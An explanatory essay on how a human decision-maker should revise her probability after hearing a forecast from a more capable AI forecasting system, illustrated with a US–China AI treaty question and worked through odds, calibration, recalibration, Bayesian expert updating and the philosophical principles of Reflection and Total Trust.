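# How a human principal should update on forecasts from a more capable AI advisor

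## What is the problem of the more capable advisor?

People who have to make a decision can often ask someone who knows more about it, as a patient asks a physician or a minister asks scientific staff. Philosophers and statisticians have long asked how far an expert's opinion should change one's own, and AI systems that forecast with probabilities have given the question a new form. The principal is the person who receives such a forecast and must form a belief or make a decision. The advisor is the forecaster, here usually an AI system. Each has a credence in the claim at issue, which is the probability they assign to it. The problem is how far the principal should move her credence when an advisor that forecasts better than she does reports a different one, and she can check neither the information nor the reasoning behind it.

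The essayist Scott Alexander encountered this problem in July 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He consulted two AI forecasting systems, FutureSearch and Preseen. Such systems usually consist of a large language model inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. Alexander asked for the probability that the United States and China would conclude a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%.

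Alexander did not accept the figures because he thought the question probably fell outside what these systems are good at. He added that AI experts had in the past predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock made famous). Alexander had a stake in the answer, since the movement he belongs to had just put its money and energy into achieving such a treaty, and he conceded that it looked bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they challenged his worldview. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written that November, Alexander (2026) still considered it an open question how far success on ordinary forecasting questions carries over to other kinds. On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about level with the best humans. In the summer 2026 season on the forecasting site Metaculus,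 ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the margin statistically insignificant.

Simplifying the case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that one in ten agreements of this general sort comes about, so a forecaster with no particular evidence would start from a base rate of 10%. The principal, who has some evidence of her own, estimates 20%, and the advisor reports 2%. The 2% is modeled on Preseen's answer, but the 10% and 20% are invented, and Alexander gives no probability of his own in the essay. He also reports no deadline for the treaty, so assume one that the principal and advisor both know. Otherwise they might differ only because they had answered different questions.

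### What the principal cannot see

If the principal could examine everything the advisor had looked at and follow each step of its reasoning, she could weigh the evidence herself, and the forecast would add nothing. In practice she sees much less. Alexander also asked FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (helper processes that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it returned a probability of 7%, with a page of reasons and a list of 212 sources.

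A principal could read all 212, but then she might as well have made the forecast without help. The page of reasons is quicker to read. It lists considerations, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. It does not show how much each one counted, or why together they come to 7% rather than 3% or 15%. She may find every reason sensible and still be unable to check the figure.

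Even if she trusts the research completely, a principal may not know whether the advisor already has her evidence. Alexander, for example, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) a scenario from a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, that depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China. He had contributed some of the writing, seen an earlier draft, and recommended grants to organizations working on the verification technology. Plan A came out after the two systems had given their answers, so they cannot have read the published version. But much else that bears on the treaty was public, including the record of earlier arms control agreements, and the systems may well have taken it into account. If a principal's optimism rests on drafts and conversations, the advisor's forecast leaves out some of her evidence, but if it rests on the public record, the advisor has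 probably counted that evidence already, and she would be wrong to count it again.

The people behind Plan A were more hopeful than the AI systems. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually gave the plan a 3 to 15% chance of coming about. Because the plan includes the agreement, even the least hopeful of them must give the agreement at least 3%, which is higher than the AI forecasts of 1% and 2.2% (ignoring differences in how each side framed the event). The gap could come from things they knew and the systems did not, or equally from fondness for their own plan, and the AI forecasts don't help us decide which.

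### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds are easier to use than probabilities for comparing two opinions or adding up evidence. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
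| Base rate | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| Principal | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| Advisor | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |

The principal's and advisor's forecasts are 18 percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of more than twelve. An 18-point gap between 50% and 32% would be a factor of only about two.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. To update, one multiplies the odds by this ratio or adds its logarithm to the log-odds. For example, in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). One would expect such a step somewhat more often if a slowdown treaty is coming than if it is not, though the agreement is not itself such a treaty. Suppose, again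 with invented figures, that the channel has a 60% chance of appearing if the treaty is coming and a 40% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 6, and the probability rises from the base rate of 10% to about 14%. In log-odds, −2.20 plus 0.41 gives −1.79.

Some friendly headlines should prompt a smaller update. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Governments that don't intend to slow AI down could easily agree to that, so the agreement's likelihood ratio is arguably closer to 1, the value at which evidence doesn't change the odds.

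We can also work backwards from a credence to the strength of the evidence behind it. To move from the base rate of 10% to 20%, the principal must have treated her evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 2.25. An advisor that started from the same base rate and ended at 2% must have found evidence with a ratio of 9/49, or about 0.18, which means the evidence is more than five times as probable if there will be no treaty as if there will be one.

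Alexander's refusal implies a strong claim about the advisor. A principal who hears 2% and doesn't change her estimate at all is treating the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, as though the advisor were equally likely to give that figure whether or not the treaty was coming. That may be nearly right for a question far from anything the advisor can handle, but doubt about how well the advisor does on unusual questions is not enough to establish it.

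### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time, those to which she gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and so on. A calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell which events are more likely than others. Suppose ten out of a hundred questions turn out yes. Someone who answers 10% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one question from another. A forecaster who answers 40% to the ten that turn out yes and 30% to the other ninety is badly calibrated, but she separates the two groups perfectly, and anyone who knew her habits could read her 40% as a certainty. Most forecasters worth asking have some of both qualities. For example, one who gives 2% to fifty of the questions, of which one turns out yes, and 18% to the other fifty, of which nine do, is perfectly calibrated and has some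 ability to tell the questions apart.

The usual measures of accuracy mix the two qualities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If no treaty comes, the principal's 20% forecast scores 0.20², or 0.04, and the advisor's 2% forecast scores 0.0004. If the treaty does come, the principal scores 0.64 and the advisor 0.96. Averaged over the hundred questions, the forecaster who always answers 10% scores 0.090, and the one who divides them between 2% and 18% scores 0.084. The perfect sorter, whose forecasts are all 40% or 30%, does worst at 0.117.

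The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0, and all others are negative. Without a treaty, the principal scores −0.22 and the advisor −0.02. With a treaty, she scores −1.61 and the advisor −3.91. The Brier and log scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

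Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her actual credence. If a principal believes 20% and reports 20%, she expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. If she reports 10% or 30% instead, she expects 0.17.

Published scores often use another scale. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains the one used by the benchmark ForecastBench, on which an infallible oracle would get 100 and someone who answers 50% to everything would get 50. Superforecasters typically get 68.9. Harford imagines a forecaster who gives 68.9% to events that all happen and 31.1% to events that all fail to happen. She would also get 68.9, but unlike real superforecasters, she would sort events perfectly and be poorly calibrated. Two forecasters can therefore have the same score even though someone who hears a single probability from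 one of them should treat it quite differently depending on which one gave it.

### Three senses of "more capable"

An advisor that scores better than the principal may have more information, reason better from the same information, or be better calibrated. The right response to a forecast of 2% depends on which of these is true.

Suppose first that the advisor is better informed. If its evidence is entirely separate from hers, she should count both in full. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1 to 9 by her factor of 2.25 and the advisor's factor of 9/49 gives odds of 9 to 196, or a probability of about 4.4%. If the advisor's evidence already includes all of hers, she should adopt its 2%, because multiplying by her 2.25 again would count her evidence twice.

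When the advisor reasons better from the same facts, there is no separate evidence to combine. Suppose the principal grants that a treaty needs four things to go right, each with a 40% chance once the earlier ones have. The chance of all four is 2.6%. If she had settled on 20%, she made a mistake, and an advisor that multiplied correctly can fix it without giving her any new facts. Usually she will not be able to confirm the mistake so directly. She may think it 90% likely that the advisor has read the evidence correctly and 10% likely that she has. Her credence should then be the average of their two forecasts, weighted by those probabilities, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. This figure depends on how likely each of them is to be wrong, whereas the 4.4% depended on how much separate evidence each of them held.

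If she is less well calibrated than the advisor, she should first correct her own forecast using her track record. Suppose the events to which she gives 20% happen only 12% of the time. She should then lower her forecast for the treaty to 12% before the advisor reports anything. The advisor's 2% needs no such correction because the advisor is well calibrated, but good calibration does not show whether it has evidence she lacks. An advisor that always reported the base rate of 10% would also be perfectly calibrated, and its forecast should not move her at all. This advisor's forecast differs from the base rate, so it must have some evidence. If that evidence is separate from hers, the earlier calculation applies with 12% in place of 20%, and gives about 2.4%.

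The differences between 2%, 2.4%, 3.8% and 4.4% are small in percentage points, but a funder who would support work on the treaty only if its chances were above 3% would fund it at 3.8% or 4.4% and not at the lower two. Real advisors also seldom differ from their principals in only one respect. A system that gets through 212 sources in five minutes will have found facts that Alexander hadn't seen, and may have combined them more carefully than he would, but Alexander had read a draft of Plan A.

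## What does Bayes' rule say to do with an advisor's probability?

The figures of 2% and 4.4% come from treating the advisor's forecast as evidence, just as one would treat a headline about US–China relations. The decision analyst Peter Morris worked out this approach in the 1970s, and in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) he presented it as the first theory of using experts that fully agrees with the Bayesian view of probability. Irene Valsecchi's survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) compares consulting an expert to performing an experiment, because one doesn't know the result beforehand and updates on it when it arrives. The expert's probability sums up what the expert knows, but the person who asked for it treats it as data.

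The method came to be known as supra-Bayesian updating, and by the time Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*, it had a substantial literature. Its central formula is Bayes' rule in odds form, with the report as the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | event) / P(report | no event)

The two probabilities on the right are the principal's own, and together they form her model of the advisor. To find them, Valsecchi suggests that she imagine an honest clairvoyant has told her the treaty will come, and ask how likely the advisor would then be to report 2%. She then does the same for the case where the clairvoyant says it won't. Suppose her answers are 9% and 49%. The likelihood ratio is 9/49, so her odds fall from 1/4 to 9/196, which is the 4.4% probability from before. If she thinks the advisor is incompetent, her two answers will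 be the same and she will stay at 20%.

Because the report is data, its meaning depends on how the advisor came to issue it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which each run can submit only probabilities between 2% and 98%. If a run returns 2%, the model may have arrived at 2% or at one in a million, so a principal who knows about the limit should read the answer as "2% or less". The theory also assumes that the advisor reports honestly and has no interest in what the principal does with the answer.

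### Nested and separate evidence

Few people could confidently answer the clairvoyant's questions about an AI system. But if the advisor is calibrated, the principal can calculate the likelihood ratio from its reported probability and the base rate.

Someone who knew only the base rate of 10% would move to 2% on hearing that figure from a calibrated advisor. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore the new odds divided by the old, (1/49)/(1/9), which is the same 9/49 as before. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) derives the general relation, assuming only that the listener would adopt the expert's number if she heard nothing else.

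The principal has evidence of her own, which has already taken her to odds of 1/4. She can use the same ratio of 9/49 if her evidence and the advisor's are conditionally independent. This means that, once we suppose the treaty will come (or that it won't), learning what she has seen would not change how likely the advisor is to say 2%. Her odds are then

(1/4) × (1/49) / (1/9) = 9/196, or a probability of about 4.4%.

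She divides by 1/9 because the base rate is already part of both her 1/4 and the advisor's 1/49. Multiplying the two odds without dividing would count the rarity of such treaties twice and give her 0.5%.

A variant of an example from Weatherson shows the double counting. An urn holds 5 white marbles and 45 black ones, and someone secretly marks one of the fifty. The principal looks into a jar that contains the marked marble and nine others drawn at random. The advisor looks into a second jar, with the same marked marble and nine fresh ones. Neither can tell which marble is marked, so each one's probability that it is white is the share of white marbles in their own jar. If each jar has one white marble in ten, both say 10%, which is what they would have said before looking. Neither has learned anything about the marked marble's color, so the principal should stay at 10%. Multiplying the odds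 without dividing out the base rate would give her odds of 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1.2%.

If each jar has two white marbles, both forecasters say 20%, and the right answer is 36%, since the combined odds are (1/4) × (1/4) / (1/9) = 9/16. The answer is higher than either forecast because each forecaster has separate evidence that the marble is white. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this effect synergy in *Updating on the Credences of Others*.

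This calculation assumes that the advisor and the principal have separate evidence. The statistician Simon French warned about the "yes-man", an expert who only repeats the opinion of the person asking. If a principal tells such an advisor that her probability is 20%, hears 20% back and treats it as separate evidence, she will go up to 36% by counting her own opinion twice.

When the advisor already has all her evidence, the calculation changes. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who pool everything they know and agree on a probability. One of them then goes off to collect more evidence while the other stays at home. When the first returns with a new number, the one who stayed at home should adopt it. Easwaran and colleagues handle this case and the previous one with a single device, the "break-even point", which is the report that would leave the listener where she was. If the evidence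 is separate, the break-even point is the base rate, because an advisor that found nothing would report 10%. If the principal's evidence is nested inside the advisor's, it is her own 20%, because an advisor that found nothing more than she had would agree with her. The likelihood ratio of the report is then (1/49)/(1/4), or 4/49, and her odds are

(1/4) × (4/49) = 1/49, or a probability of 2%.

The same report is more than twice as strong in the nested case (a ratio of 0.08 rather than 0.18), because an advisor that had seen her reasons for optimism and still reported 2% must have found more opposing evidence than one that hadn't seen those reasons.

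The advisor is equally well calibrated in both cases, but the principal should adopt its probability only in the nested one. Dennis Lindley, another statistician whose work Valsecchi surveys, called an expert "probability calibrated" when the listener adopts the expert's opinion as her own. An advisor can be probability calibrated for one listener but not for another who has private information.

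Most real cases fall in between, and for these it is easier to start from the advisor's odds than the principal's. She multiplies 1/49 by the likelihood ratio of the evidence she has that the advisor lacks. In the nested case there is no such evidence, so the ratio is 1 and she ends at 2%. If all her evidence is separate, the ratio is 2.25 and she ends at 4.4%. Suppose her 2.25 is the product of 1.5 from the history of arms control, which the advisor will have read about, and 1.5 from unpublished drafts. Only the drafts are new to the advisor, so she ends at 3.0%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2024) builds on a result of Franz Dietrich's about opinions on objective chances, where multiplying odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own without one's seeing it.

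Conditional independence can fail even when two people have done separate research. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a coin that is either fair or lands heads two times in three. Two people have separate evidence about which kind it is, and each gives heads a probability of 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is too high because even the biased coin lands heads only 67% of the time. Their evidence is about the coin, not the toss, so they should first combine their opinions about the coin, which gives 63%. Similarly, much of the evidence about treaties shows whether conditions favor an agreement, but the outcome still depends a good deal on luck. Two forecasters who both find conditions favorable should together be more confident in the treaty than either was alone, but less confident than multiplying their odds implies.

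### Correcting a miscalibrated advisor

If the advisor is not calibrated, the principal should first replace its report with the probability that such reports deserve. The usual correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit P = a + b × logit(report)

Here logit means log-odds, and P is the corrected probability. This method, called Platt scaling, estimates a and b from past forecasts whose outcomes are known. The constant a corrects for an advisor that generally leans toward yes or no, such as the basketball fan in Easwaran and colleagues' paper who is always too hopeful about the Los Angeles Clippers.

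The slope b corrects for overconfidence or underconfidence. If b is between 0 and 1, the advisor is overconfident. Its forecasts are more extreme than its evidence warrants, and the correction makes them less extreme. If b is above 1, the advisor is underconfident, and the correction makes its forecasts more extreme. If b is 0, the forecasts carry no information, and if b is negative, the principal should lower their own probability when the advisor's rises.

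With a slope of 0.8, the adjustment to a forecast of 2% depends on the intercept a. If a is 0, the line leaves forecasts of 50% unchanged and moves all others toward 50%, so 2% becomes 4.3%. But an overconfident forecaster of rare events probably gives probabilities that are too far from the base rate, not too far from 50%. If a is chosen so that a forecast of 10% stays at 10%, 2% becomes 2.8%. The principal would adopt 2.8% in the nested case, and would end at 6.1% if her evidence were separate from the advisor's.

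Human experts are often overconfident. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, cite psychologists' findings that experts' ranges for uncertain quantities tend to be too narrow, and propose a Bayesian model to correct for it. Language models, by contrast, have a reputation for hedging toward 50%, so some researchers multiply the log odds of their forecasts by a fixed √3 (about 1.73), which would turn 2% into 0.12%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that applying this correction to the averaged forecasts of a group of models made the Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

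Estimating the line for each model works better, at least for models that need it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports fitting both a and b on half of the cases and applying them to the other half. The Brier scores of four untrained models improved by 0.077 to 0.102, which was most of their shortfall. Those of three trained models improved by at most 0.007. The correction hardly changed how well any model's forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones, because a straight line with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order. Murphy also found small gains from recalibrating Kimi K2.5, but no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A principal with a strong advisor should therefore probably start from a slope near 1 and move away from it only if that advisor's own record gives her reason to.

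### Doubt about the advisor itself

Recalibration corrects an advisor's systematic errors. A principal may also worry that the advisor has failed altogether on this question, perhaps because its searches found the wrong material or because nothing like the treaty has happened before. If it has failed, its report is equally likely whether or not the treaty is coming, so her probability would stay at 20%.

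Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the report is uninformative in this way, and an 80% chance that the advisor is sound and has all her evidence. She takes a weighted average again, this time of what she would believe in each case:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

If her evidence is separate from the advisor's, 4.4% takes the place of 2% and she ends at 7.5%.

This kind of doubt keeps her probability between 4% and 84%, whatever the advisor reports. If the advisor reported zero, the second term would still contribute 0.2 × 20%, or 4%, and a report of 100% would add only 80 points to that. Recalibration has no such limits. With the slope of 0.8 that leaves 10% unchanged, a forecast of one in a million becomes about one in 98,000.

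The floor can make a forecast useless for a decision. The funder who supports work on the treaty only if its chances are above 3% will support it whatever the advisor says, if she starts at 20% and has this much doubt. A report of 2% would change her decision only if she put the chance that it is uninformative below one in eighteen. Even if she put that chance at one half, the report would still lower her probability from 20% to 11%.

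All of this assumes that a failed advisor and a sound one are equally likely to issue the same report. Otherwise the report is also evidence about whether the advisor has failed, and she must update her 20% probability of failure before she takes the average. Suppose a failed advisor tends to give a low number to anything unfamiliar, and is four times as likely as a sound one to report 2%. After a report of 2%, the probability of failure rises to 50% and her average is 11%. If a failed advisor instead usually reports something near 50%, and is only a quarter as likely as a sound one to report 2%, the probability of failure drops to about 6%. Her average is then 3.1%, which is below the earlier floor.

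She can get some idea of which case she is in by asking the advisor about other unprecedented events. If it gives about 2% to all of them, its 2% for the treaty deserves less attention.

A very extreme forecast can be less persuasive than a moderate one. If a sound advisor would have grounds to forecast 0.01% on one such question in a thousand, and a failed advisor would give that forecast on one in fifty, then a principal who hears 0.01% should think it 83% likely that the advisor has failed. Her own credence should be about 17%, far higher than if she had heard 2%.

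### Does anyone have the probabilities this requires?

The main objection to supra-Bayesian updating is that it requires probabilities that no human has. To apply it fully, the principal would have to decide, before asking, how likely the advisor is to give each possible answer if the event will happen and if it won't. Easwaran and colleagues accept Bayesian conditioning as the correct standard for anyone who has these probabilities, but they calculate how quickly the task grows. If one other person has opinions about two propositions, in steps of 25 percentage points, there are 140 possibilities to consider. With two such people and steps of 10 points, there are more than 300,000. They also give the example of being introduced to a professor from a distant university. You may have good reason to respect her judgment, but you can't have had any prior opinions about what she would think.

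The objection is stronger when the advisor is more capable than the principal. A teacher can guess what a student would conclude from a set of documents, because she can read them herself and knows the usual mistakes. The principal can't do this for an advisor that finds sources and draws conclusions that she wouldn't have. If she could predict in detail how its report depended on the state of the world, she would have little need for the report.

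But she needs a likelihood ratio only for the report she actually receives, and she can get one without simulating the advisor's reasoning if she knows how often its past forecasts at that probability came true. People rely on thermometers in the same way, without knowing how they work. The calculations above used the base rate, her own credence, the advisor's report, a guess at how much of her evidence the advisor had, and a guess at the chance that it had failed. A record of past forecasts adds a and b. This is a crude model of the advisor, but a person can write it down.

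Simple rules can also give exactly the same answer as full conditioning. Easwaran and colleagues suppose that an expert rounds her probabilities to the nearest tenth, and that the listener expects each report in proportion to its size if the event is coming. A report of 20% then has a probability of 2/55 if the event is coming and 8/55 if it isn't. The ratio is 1/4, which is the odds of 20%. A listener who multiplies her own odds by the expert's therefore gets the right result without calculating these probabilities, and many other sets of expectations lead to the same ratio. Weatherson makes a similar reply to the complaint about complexity. He computed exact answers for pairs of experts whose jars shared some marbles, and found that a short formula came close to them using one guessed number for how independent the experts' evidence was.

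A principal can update coherently even if she can say only what report she expects on average. Valsecchi describes a 1985 result by Christian Genest and Mark Schervish in which she starts from her own credence and adds a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual report and the one she expected. If her credence is 20%, she expected a report of 15% and her multiple is one half, a report of 2% lowers her credence to 13.5%. She still has to choose the multiple, and it has to be small enough that no possible report would push her credence below 0% or above 100%.

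Whether a coarse model is good enough depends on how much its answer changes when the guesses do. The principal's credence after a report of 2% from an otherwise calibrated advisor comes out as follows, if failed and sound advisors are equally likely to give that report:

| Chance that the report is uninformative | Advisor has all her evidence | Her evidence is separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
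| 5% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 12.2% |

All eight figures are well below 20%, so a principal who is unsure of every input can still tell that she should lower her probability a lot. The model is less useful to the funder with a threshold of 3%, because two of the figures are below it and six are above. In the first two rows, the figures depend heavily on whether the advisor had the principal's evidence, which she can partly assess by checking which of her reasons were public. In the last row, this hardly matters, and the figures depend almost entirely on the chance that the advisor has failed. That chance is the hardest input to estimate for an unprecedented treaty, and a more detailed model of the advisor would also require it.

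## When is it coherent to adopt the advisor's probability outright?

When a sound advisor already had all of the principal's evidence, Bayes' rule took her to exactly the advisor's 2%. She could have skipped the arithmetic and copied the number. Philosophers call the general policy of copying Reflection. Write π for the principal's probabilities before she hears the forecast, and P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. The principal obeys Reflection about a claim q if

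π(q | P(q) = t) = t

for every number t that the expert might report.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Evidence*, traces the idea to Brian Skyrms, Bas van Fraassen and Haim Gaifman. Van Fraassen's 1984 version concerned one's own future opinions. If someone supposes that tomorrow morning she will give rain a 70% chance, she should, on that supposition, give it 70% now. In 1988 Gaifman stated the rule for experts in general, defining an expert as a source whose probabilities one treats in this way. Reflection therefore describes complete deference but does not settle who deserves it.

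### More evidence or better judgment

The philosopher Ned Hall called an advisor that knows more than the principal a database expert, and one that judges evidence better an analyst expert. She can copy a database expert's number if it already has all her evidence. An analyst expert may lack something she knows, so she should adopt the probability it would give if it had her evidence too. If E is that evidence, and π already takes E into account, the rule becomes

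π(q | P(q | E) = t) = t

Adam Elga drew much the same distinction in 2007, using "guru" for an advisor whose judgment one adopts only after adding one's own information.

The two rules can give different answers about the treaty. When the only evidence the advisor lacked was a set of unpublished drafts, the principal ended at 3.0% because she gave the drafts a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But if the advisor judges evidence better than she does, she should use its reading of the drafts instead of her own. If it would give them a ratio of only 1.1, its odds would go from 1/49 to 1.1/49, and she should end at 2.2%. She can find out its reading by showing it the drafts and asking again. If the drafts are confidential, she has to guess how the advisor would read them.

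### Experts that doubt themselves

So far the principal has known which advisor to listen to. Now suppose there are two AI systems, A and B, and one is better at forecasting treaties. A go-between knows which one and passes on its probabilities without naming it. "The expert" now means whichever system is better. The systems may not know which of them is better either. Philosophers call an expert modest if it is not certain that it is the one worth deferring to.

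Reflection fails for modest experts, which are unsure whether they are the expert. In a case adapted from Dorst, the expert is whichever of two systems, A and B, is better. A is certain that it is better, while B thinks the chances are even. The go-between tells the principal that the expert gives a probability of 50% to the claim that A is better. Under Reflection, the principal should adopt 50%. But only B would give that answer, so B must be the expert, and the principal's probability that A is better should be zero.

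For the general proof, let ρ be a complete set of probabilities that a modest expert might have, so that ρ gives less than 100% to the claim that the expert's probabilities are ρ. Reflection about every claim at once requires π(· | P = ρ) = ρ. For the claim P = ρ itself, the left side is 1, because the principal is supposing that P = ρ, but the right side is less than 1, because the expert is modest. So nobody can obey Reflection about everything while leaving open that the expert is modest.

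The proof uses a claim about the expert, but the same problem may arise for claims about treaties, because which system is better can depend on how the world is. Suppose A's methods work well only when governments are bargaining in good faith. Then learning that B is the better system is bad news for the treaty, and B did not have that information when it made its forecast.

Hall, David Lewis and Elga proposed a repair, known as New Reflection. The principal adopts the probabilities that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert:

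π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ)

This is the rule for an analyst expert, where the evidence the expert lacks is that it is the expert. The rule gives the right answer in the case above because if B learned that it was the better system, it would also assign zero probability to A being the better one.

New Reflection has a serious gap, which *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates with an example that fits the same two systems. Suppose each system thinks it 80% likely that the other is better, while the principal thinks the chances are even. On the supposition that A is the expert, she is certain that A is better, and so would A be if it learned this. The same goes for B, so she satisfies New Reflection. Yet the expert always favors the wrong system. If she lets it place an even-money bet of $1 on which system is better, it bets on the other one and she loses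 the dollar every time, so she knows it is an anti-expert. New Reflection allows this because it constrains only what she thinks of the expert's opinions after its self-doubt is removed, and the opinions she receives still contain that doubt.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues suggest that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, that it be made using the expert's probabilities rather than your own. They compare this to granting someone power of attorney. The anti-expert fails this test. An expert passes it if we change the systems' opinions so that A gives a 90% probability that A is better and B gives an 80% probability that B is, while the principal remains undecided. Bets based on the expert's probabilities now always win, whereas she would expect to break even on her own. Whichever system is better, its probabilities are closer to the truth than hers, so she would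 let it make any decision that depended on which system is better. But she does not obey Reflection. If the go-between reports a probability of 90% that A is better, only A can have given that figure, so she moves to 100% rather than 90%.

Her response goes beyond the report, but in the same direction. Dorst and colleagues turn this into a principle that they call Total Trust. Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as the payoff of a gamble or the number of inches of rain next week, and write E(X) for the expert's estimate of it and E<sub>π</sub>(X) for the principal's. She totally trusts the expert if

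E<sub>π</sub>(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own becomes at least t. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". For a claim that is true or false, X is 1 or 0 and the estimates are probabilities, so hearing "at least 90%" should take her to 90% or higher.

Their main theorem is that Total Trust and the preference for letting the expert decide are equivalent. An example shows why the preference requires Total Trust. Suppose Total Trust fails because the principal would value a gamble at only $8 on learning that the expert values it at $10 or more. Now suppose the expert can choose for her between the gamble and a fixed sum just under $10. The expert takes the gamble when it values it at $10 or more and the fixed sum otherwise. Whenever it takes the gamble, the principal expects to get $8 when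 she could have had almost $10, so she would rather take the fixed sum every time than let the expert decide.

A second theorem connects trust with accuracy. The principal totally trusts the expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every proper scoring rule. A better expected score on one rule is not enough. In another of their examples, an expert gives a claim either 90% or 40%, each half of the time. The claim is true in 80% of the cases where the expert gives 90% and in none where it gives 40%. The principal starts from 40%, for which she expects a Brier score of 0.24. She expects the expert to score 0.165, which is much better. But on hearing 90% she should move only to 80%. Suppose a contract costs 85 cents and pays $1 if the claim is true. An expert reporting 90% would buy it for her, and she would expect to lose 5 cents. She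 therefore has good reason not to let the expert decide for her at every price.

Trusting the expert about each claim separately is not enough either. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible outcomes in which the principal trusts the expert about every claim, and even about every claim conditional on another. She gives the outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble pays 29 in the first outcome, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. All three sets of probabilities the expert might have make the gamble look profitable, so the expert would always accept it. But the gamble loses 0.26 on average by the principal's own probabilities. Total Trust therefore has to cover quantities of all kinds. A funder whose payoff depends on whether she gets a treaty, a weaker agreement or nothing needs more than trust in the advisor's probability of a treaty.

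The theory also restricts which experts can deserve such trust. Each possible expert's opinion must be a weighted average of what it would think on learning that it was the expert and what the other candidates think. A met this condition when it gave itself 90%, which is between the 100% it would have given on learning that it was better and B's 20%. The anti-expert fails the condition because A gave itself 20%, which is not between 100% and B's 80%.

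The principal's probability must also be an average of the probabilities the advisor might report. If she were 95% sure that A was better, she could not totally trust an advisor whose answer would be either 90% or 20%. If she gives the treaty 20% and is certain that the advisor will report less than 5%, she doesn't yet trust it in this sense. She should either lower her figure before she asks or admit that she does not intend to defer.

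### Why 75% can mean 70%

Under Total Trust, a principal can still correct a forecast from someone she knows to be the better forecaster. Suppose a weather forecaster, Alice, only gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Over 200 days the principal expects the following.

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
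| 25% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 80 of the 200 days, so the principal's probability of rain is 40% before she hears a forecast. If she learns only that Alice gives rain at least 75%, her probability should be exactly 75%, because it rains on 45 of the 60 days in the first two rows. If she learns only that Alice gives it at most 25%, her probability should be exactly 25%, because it rains on 35 of those 140 days. Her probability also stays within the bound at every other threshold, so she totally trusts Alice about rain. But if she learns that the forecast is precisely 75%, she should move to 70%. Alice is somewhat overconfident when she gives 75%, but the days with forecasts of at least 75% also include those on which she is certain of rain and right, which brings the overall rate up to 75%.

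The principal can therefore use any of three probabilities, and she can rank them in advance. The last column of the next table is based on a contract, offered each day, that pays $1 if it rains. Its price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, and the buyer accepts whenever her probability is higher than the price.

| Probability used | Expected Brier score | Average profit per day |
|---|---|---|
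| The principal's own, before the forecast | 0.240 | 8.0 cents |
| Alice's forecast | 0.172 | 11.4 cents |
| The principal's own, after hearing the forecast | 0.166 | 11.7 cents |

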